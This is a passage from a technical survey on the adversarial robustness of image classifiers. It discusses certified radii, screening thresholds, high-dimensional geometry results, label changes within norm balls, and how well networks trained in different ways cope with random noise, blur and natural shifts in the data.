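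A threshold of 0.010 also rejected every adversarial example from two attacks that look for the smallest harmful change. This is expected, because such attacks stop just beyond the boundary, where the radius is tiny. An attacker who knows about the screening can move the image further past the boundary. Suppose the original image has radius r and the system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least t. All points inside a ball of radius t around an accepted adversarial example get the wrong label, while all points inside a ball of radius r around the original get the right one. The insides of these balls cannot overlap, so the attacker has to move the image by at least r + t, which is t more than without screening. For an image with the average radius of 0.0175, a threshold of 0.010 raises that distance to at least 0.0275.

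Results were weaker on CIFAR-10, where the networks were only 65% to 74% accurate. In one network, the average radius was 0.0017 for correctly classified images and 0.0009 for misclassified ones, but it was also 0.0017 for adversarial examples from a one-step attack. That attack takes a step of fixed size, which can carry an image well past the decision boundary. Radius thresholds also do not transfer between networks. The average radius of correctly classified MNIST images ranged from 0.0028 to 0.0249 across networks, so a threshold of 0.010 would reject most of these images in some networks.

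Liu and colleagues suggest a further check, which assumes that the radii of correctly classified images follow a normal distribution. They report that 25 of the 34 networks passed a normality test at the 0.05 level, but only 22 did according to the p-values they list. Bosman and colleagues' log-normal result also counts against the assumption. The simple threshold needs no assumption about the distribution.

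### Changing the model instead of the input

Related work also gives each prediction its own robustness value, but changes the classifier's probabilities instead of the input. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) proposed this approach in *Robustness quantification* as a way to assess how reliable individual predictions are. It applies to generative classifiers, which model the joint probability of the features and the label. *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) defines the robustness value as the smallest size of model perturbation at which the prediction could change.

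For example, suppose a model gives an input's features a joint probability of 0.03 with label A and 0.01 with label B. A tester could replace a share δ of the model's distribution with any other distribution. The worst replacement puts all of its probability on these features with label B. The labels then tie when 0.03(1 − δ) = 0.01(1 − δ) + δ, so the robustness value is about 0.02. A larger value means that the model's probabilities could be further from the truth without changing the predicted label.

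*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares local robustness measures with standard measures of uncertainty. When the training data was unaltered, a local robustness measure was the best guide to reliability in most cases, sometimes by a wide margin. This supports the idea that robustness at a single input helps indicate whether the classifier's answer is right. But the measure is not an l_p radius, and the classifiers were naive Bayes models and generative forests, not neural networks. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (De Bock and Lassance, 2026) later extended the approach to classifiers that model only the label given the features, and used it to choose between classifiers for each input.

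### Must inputs lie close to errors?

If nearly all inputs had to lie near an error in high dimension, a small radius would be unavoidable and would reveal little about a particular network. Shafahi and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2018, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* restates with a misprint corrected. It has three assumptions:

1. Every coordinate of an input lies between 0 and 1, so the inputs form a cube.
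2. The probability density of the class is never more than U, where U = 1 would mean that the class is spread evenly over the cube.
3. The classifier gives the label of that class to less than half of the cube's volume.

A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within an l_2 distance d of a point with a different label, with probability at least

1 − U × e^(−πd²) / (2πd).

The proof uses the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional cube lies close to any set that fills at least half of it. For U = 1 and d = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. At n = 3,072 the cube's diagonal is 55.4, so a distance of 1 is very short, corresponding to a typical change of 0.018 per coordinate.

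Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so their density there must be enormous, and they do not satisfy the second assumption with a small U. Pal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. They also showed that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are localised and far enough apart.

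*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* estimates how small these sets are by fitting a box around at least 30,000 images of each class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80n), or 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. If U is the inverse of that volume, the theorem gives no information about distances below about 28, which is more than the distance from the centre of the cube to a corner. The boxes may be too small, because the researchers made these images by altering only 300 originals per class. But for the theorem to apply at a distance of 1, the volume estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

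Classes can still lie close to a boundary without filling the cube. Sutton and colleagues analyse a model in which each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres are a short distance apart. If that distance is 0.1 and the balls have n = 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres classifies at least 98.9% of points correctly. However, only about one in ten million points is on the correct side and more than 0.15 from the boundary.

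This model also weakens the objection about position, because the choice of test point would hardly affect the radius. Points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball differ very little along any one direction, so with the centres 1 apart, nearly every input would have a radius between 0.44 and 0.56. The wide spread of radii that Bosman and colleagues measured shows that real images and networks do not follow such a simple pattern.

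### Larger images and untrained networks

The theorem does not establish whether radii shrink in practice as the number of input coordinates grows. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests this by reducing the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and training 16 networks for each size and data set. It measures the mean squared change per coordinate at which an attack succeeds on 90% of correctly classified images. Multiplying this by the number of coordinates, n, and taking the square root gives an l_2 distance. The table shows results for the most robust network at each size.

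| Data set | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | l_2 distance, 64 × 64 | l_2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, labelled by generator | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

As images get larger, the change to each pixel in an adversarial example becomes much fainter, and the paper concludes that such examples become easier to construct. The l_2 distance, however, rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6. Enlarging an adversarial image from 64 to 400 pixels across would multiply the l_2 length of the change by 6.25, so the distance grew more slowly than the images did. Some ordinary networks did worse. For a standard ResNet-50 that identified the source of generated images, the l_2 distance fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Whether the radius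 grows or shrinks with image size can therefore depend on both the network and the measure of change.

Small radii may also come partly from the design of the network. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a convolutional network with random weights usually changes its label close to any given input. If most of the input's coordinates are not close to zero, the l_2 distance to the change is at most of the order of the input's l_2 norm divided by √n, and a single step along the gradient is enough to change the label. The result requires a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. This excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work for it.

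The input's length divided by √n is a typical pixel value, which does not grow with image size. In an untrained network of this kind, almost any image is therefore close to the boundary, wherever it lies in relation to other images. The theorem does not cover trained networks. In the experiments on larger images, the l_2 distances for the most robust trained networks grew with image size. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* leaves open how much of the remaining vulnerability comes from high-dimensional geometry and the data, and how much from the architecture.

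## Whether a larger radius means fewer failures in use

A certificate can rule out a failure only when the changed input stays inside the certified ball, and many everyday changes to images are much larger than that. The table gives approximate sizes for five such changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The small image has 32 × 32 pixels and the photograph has 224 × 224, or 150,528 colour values.

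| Change | l_∞ size | l_2 size, small image | l_2 size, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 256 levels | 0.002 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Faint sensor noise | 0.04 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| Raindrop on the lens | 0.3 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Brightness raised by 10% of the full range | 0.1 | 5.5 | 38.8 |
| Sharp-edged object moved by one pixel | 1 | 7.7 | 20.5 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per value. The raindrop changes every value by 0.3 in a square one eighth as wide as the image. The object is a white square on a black background, a little under a third as wide as the image, and moving it sideways switches two columns of pixels between black and white. If the square were only 0.2 brighter than its background, the changes from moving it would be a fifth as large.

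Rounding is the only change that stays within an l_∞ distance of 8/255 (0.031), and it also stays within 2/255 (0.0078). The earlier randomized smoothing example certified an l_2 radius of 1.16, which on the small image covers rounding and faint noise but none of the other changes. Certifying the brightness change with 100,000 noisy copies would require a σ of at least 1.45, more than the full range from black to white.

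These sizes support Huang and colleagues' complaint that rain and changes of light often move an input outside its safe ball. But they don't show that the classifier then fails, because that depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, as in the earlier linear example.

A ball large enough to contain these changes can also contain images of a different class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a change of l_2 length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple. A random change of the same length is imperceptible. If the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, raising its brightness by 10% is a change about twice as long as the pineapple change. A classifier with a radius large enough to cover the brightness change would therefore have to label the pineapple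 image as a goldfinch.

A tester who cares about brightness can check it directly. The versions of an image with brightness shifts between −0.1 and 0.1 form a line segment, and a verifier can check that segment instead of a ball. The proof then covers only brightness, so the tester has to know which changes to expect, whereas one of the main attractions of the radius was that it didn't require this knowledge.

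### What attackers change

Few real attackers have to stay within a small ball, although the case for the radius began with attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defences against small changes study abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. In one of its examples, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a filter that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want to see the match and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Even a crop that shifts the picture by one pixel can change it by more than the usual certified radii.

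Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the limits they face. Someone pirating a video has to preserve its content. The author of a malicious program has to keep it working, but may be free to write it in many ways. Someone who plays a recording to make a voice assistant unlock a door may only need the sound to seem innocent. The last two attackers don't have to start from a correctly classified input, so there is no given input around which to certify a radius. The radius is most relevant to an attacker who receives an input chosen by someone else and must alter it without anyone noticing. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who study a set of limits on attackers for security reasons to give at least one realistic example of where those limits apply.

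They exempt from this criticism earlier work on spam filters that limited the number of changes and gave a realistic reason for doing so. The criticism also doesn't refute Carlini and colleagues' argument that a network which fails after tiny changes will almost certainly fail after more realistic ones. That argument implies that a small radius is a bad sign, but it gives the owner of a copyright filter no reason to expect a large radius to help against cropping.

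### When the true label changes inside the ball

A radius can also be too large. If a safe ball crosses the true border between two classes, as in the earlier fish example, the classifier gets some of the inputs inside it wrong.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. A program rounds every pixel of a handwritten digit to 0 (black) or 1 (white) before passing the image to a network. For a digit whose pixels are already all 0 or 1, the l_∞ radius is at least 0.5, whatever the network has learned. No classifier can have a radius above 0.5 at two images with different labels, because an image whose pixels are all 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every image. Yet adding grey strokes with a value of 0.49 could turn a 1 into a clearly visible 4, and the program would erase those strokes before the image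 reached the network.

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether real networks have this fault. For each of 100 MNIST digits, they searched for the training image of a different digit that came closest after small rotations and shifts. They then altered the original to resemble that image as closely as an l_∞ limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a selection of original and altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

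| l_∞ limit | Successful automated changes | Successful changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A proof shows that one of the networks still gives at least 87% of test images their original labels after any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated changes at this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the changes made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it would limit the failure rate to 13% only if the true label stayed the same under every change of up to 0.4, and for many of these digits it did not.

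Adversarially trained networks also agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the successfully altered digits. This partly follows from the definition, since a network that keeps its label throughout a ball must miss every change of true label inside it. More surprisingly, even training at distances below 0.1 made a network worse than the ordinary one on these larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that some features predict the label in MNIST but not for digits in general. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and small changes to each pixel barely affect that number. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced but did not remove the problem.

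Finding a norm that avoids the problem is as hard as classifying the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance measure under which every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. With such a measure, one could classify a new input by comparing it with one known example of each class and choosing the class of the closest example.

### Label changes at the usual test distances

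The MNIST results may exaggerate the problem, because a distance of 0.4 is about 13 times 8/255, the distance at which researchers commonly attack CIFAR-10 networks. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which smaller changes to natural images altered what people saw. A change of 16/255 could make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

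In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues looked for images that no longer fitted their labels after being altered within a radius of 8/255. Their best network labelled 93.68% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. An image counted as still fitting its label if two of the four raters gave that label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images did not fit their labels. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network.

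Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The exact figure is uncertain, because there were few raters and most of them worked on the project, and some of the images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. But the 727 images are only about 7% of the test set, so the assumption that labels stay constant within 8/255 holds for most images in this experiment.

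The problem may grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on adversarially trained networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This may be because a network that ignores meaningless changes can be fooled only by changes that affect what the image shows. They also predict from trends in training that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation. This is close to their estimate of 90.46% for people, which assumes that people would correctly label every altered image that the network got right.

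Two other observations fit this account but are weaker evidence for it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at which the audience saw two images altered within 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, the same classes the network had predicted. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), a horse from CIFAR-10 remained easy to recognise after a change with a comparatively large l_2 length of 1.2. The paper concludes that the direction of a change matters as much as its length.

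A network can also look worse than it is when altering an image changes its true label. A verification tool reports an adversarial example whenever the network's label changes, even if the new label is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined such reports from α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They accepted a new label as reasonable if at least about 30% of a panel of other classifiers also gave it to the altered image. By this test, 5.7% of the reported errors on three MNIST networks and 3.4% on three CIFAR-10 networks were not real errors.

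These totals are sums over all the networks, because Afzal and colleagues' stated rates of 6.9% and 1.95% match only the first test in each set. They also checked the panel's verdicts by eye for one network of each kind. Their counts imply that 11.4% of the reported errors on MNIST and 5.7% of those on CIFAR-10 were reasonable labels, so the panel had missed many reasonable labels. For those images, the measured radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest real mistake.

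Some of the original digits were ambiguous. Afzal and colleagues therefore ran the MNIST checks again, allowing the network to give any label that the panel accepted for the original image. The tool could then prove 1,682 balls safe, up 7% from 1,572. Most of the failures remained, so ambiguous original digits explain only a small part of the networks' poor results.

### Which networks cope with random noise

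*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes carries over to large changes that preserve the label. Researchers know more about random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks, trained on seven data sets, by their accuracy under attack and their probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that a network still gives the correct label after random noise is added to the input.

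On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but its probabilistic robustness was 97.64% for uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack and 99.63% probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* concludes that adversarial training improves robustness to noise as a side effect, and generally does so better than methods designed for the purpose.

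However, this measure of probabilistic robustness counts only images that the network labels correctly before noise is added. This exclusion is reasonable because keeping a wrong label is not robustness, but users suffer from those mistakes too. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%. Multiplying each network's accuracy by its probabilistic robustness gives the share of all images that it labels correctly both before and after noise.

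| Training of ResNet-18 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct before and after noise of 0.03 | Noise of 0.08 | Noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On images with Gaussian noise | Near 0% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network is nine points better than the adversarially trained one, but at 0.08 it is ten points worse. If the shares change linearly between those levels, the two networks perform equally well at about 0.054, or 14 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The network trained on noisy images is at least as good as both others at all three noise levels, although an attacker can almost always defeat it. These products slightly understate performance in noise, because noise occasionally corrects a mistake.

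A user therefore needs to know how much noise to expect. If 90% of inputs have noise of 0.03 and the rest have noise of 0.12, the ordinary network gets 87.8% right, the adversarially trained one 83.1%, and the one trained on noisy images 91.5%. The adversarially trained network is more accurate than the ordinary one only if more than about 21% of inputs have the heavier noise.

### Radius, accuracy under attack and training method

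These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the radius. Adversarial training changes a network in many ways, including its accuracy on unaltered images, so a difference in failures may have other causes. Accuracy under attack is also only an indirect measure of the radius, since it gives an upper bound on the share of images whose radius exceeds one chosen distance.

This distinction could support the case for using the radius. If one network has a radius of 0.001 at every image and another has 0.01, an attack at 0.03 can succeed on every image for both. Training on noisy images may produce a similar increase in radius, since a lower error rate in noise usually goes with a greater distance to the nearest error. The average radius might then rank the ordinary and noise-trained networks correctly, even though their accuracy under attack is almost the same. Testing this would require measuring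 or bounding the radii for the same networks.

Among adversarially trained networks, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with better results in noise. *PRBench* reports figures for six standard methods and AT-PR, a variant designed to improve probabilistic robustness. The table lists these seven ResNet-18 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, again with the share of all CIFAR-10 images that each labels correctly before and after noise is added.

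| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct before and after noise of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-PR | 44.0% | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| KL-PGD | 44.8% | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| PGD | 46.3% | 83.8% | 79.5% |
| MART | 46.9% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| ALP | 48.4% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| TRADES | 49.0% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| CLP | 49.1% | 81.5% | 77.0% |

The two networks with the lowest accuracy under attack did best in random noise. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.79, mainly because the networks that were harder to attack tended to make more mistakes on unaltered images. The correlation could change with retraining, since there is only one network per method. Still, among these networks, the one with the highest accuracy under attack would be a poor choice for use in random noise.

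A fairer test of the radius would compare networks with the same training method and nearly equal accuracy. The ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds meet both conditions, and their certified shares varied widely. Measuring how often each one fails under noise, blur or shifts would show whether those with larger certified radii fail less.

### How far the 2/255 figure applies

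Training also matters for interpreting the ImageNet result that Huang and colleagues cite, in which more than 90% of the regions tested were unsafe at 2/255. A figure that high is plausible for ordinary training, since AutoAttack defeated *PRBench*'s ordinary CIFAR-10 network on every image, but it does not apply to neural networks in general. In the certification experiment mentioned earlier, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of test images safe at 2/255 for one small classifier trained to be easy to certify, so at most 34% could have been misclassified or had an error within that distance.

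That classifier's result shows that a verifier need not return "unsafe" for nearly every image. But its images were much smaller than those in ImageNet, so the result does not show how many ImageNet regions training could make safe. A radius of 2/255 is useful for comparing networks trained for robustness, but much less useful for comparing ordinary networks that fail at that radius on nearly every image. None of the larger disturbances in the first table fits inside a ball of that size.

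### Training for random changes instead of the worst one

Researchers have also tried to improve performance in noise by making adversarial training less extreme. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate training examples with a search that adds random noise at each step and moves each example towards a higher error while pulling it back towards the original image. They then give slightly less weight to the examples with the highest error. The table compares ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns again show the share of all images labelled correctly before and after noise, assuming that the published noise figures cover only images that the network labels correctly before noise is added.

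| Training | Accuracy under PGD attack | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 46.7% | 15.3% |
| One-step attack | 0.01% | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| PGD attack | 45.8% | 78.1% | 63.2% |
| Probabilistic | 32.5% | 78.8% | 66.5% |

That assumption is almost certainly right, because the paper reports a noise figure of 95.53% for a network that correctly labels only 82.44% of unaltered images. PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

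Compared with PGD training, the probabilistic method lowered accuracy under attack by 13 points and raised the share of correct answers in heavy noise by 3 points. Training on a one-step attack left the network with almost no accuracy under a PGD attack, but nearly matched PGD training at a noise level of 0.1 and fell behind only in heavier noise. A network can therefore become much more reliable in moderate noise without becoming noticeably harder to attack at the tested distance.

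*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* attributes much of the improvement to the weights, which are meant to stop extreme examples from dominating training. The weights seem too similar to have much effect, since with the suggested setting of 0.001, an example with an error of 10 gets 99.1% of the weight of an example with an error of 1. Without the weights, probabilistic robustness at 0.2 fell only from 80.62% to 79.81%, still above the 77.03% reached by PGD training. Most of the gain on this network therefore came from how the method searches for examples.

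### Blur, fog and new data

Independent noise on each pixel is only one kind of disturbance. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 had 90.68% accuracy on unaltered images. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% when the image was out of focus, and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 did better on out-of-focus images, at 72.32%, but hardly any better under motion blur, at 40.74%.

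The study cannot show whether the radius predicts these failures, because it measured neither radii nor accuracy under attack and included no adversarially trained network. The radius at an image is the same whether the camera shakes or the colours fade, but in the study almost 60% of initially correct images failed under camera shake and 23% under faded colours. So at best, the radius could predict which network fails less often, and a tester would still have to measure how often that network fails under each kind of change.

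In 2019, Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy when the corruption consists of fine detail, as random noise does, but reduces it when the corruption varies slowly across the image, as fog and changes of contrast do. Tramèr and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training for a larger radius in one norm can make a network less robust to other changes.

One possible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network not to rely on faint details. If the attacker in training may change each pixel value by up to eight levels, it can erase any detail that differs from its background by 16 levels or less, by darkening one and brightening the other. When fog halves the contrast, a detail that stood out by 30 levels stands out by only 15, so the adversarially trained network may ignore it, while a network trained in the ordinary way can still use it.

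Natural changes in the data are harder still to relate to the radius. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often gave little or no protection against natural ones. Results were generally poor, with the main exception that training on larger and more varied data sets helped in several cases. When a system moves to a new city or gets a new camera, it receives different photographs, not slightly altered copies of its test images. The new photographs usually lie far outside every certified ball, so the certificates place no limit on how many the network gets wrong.
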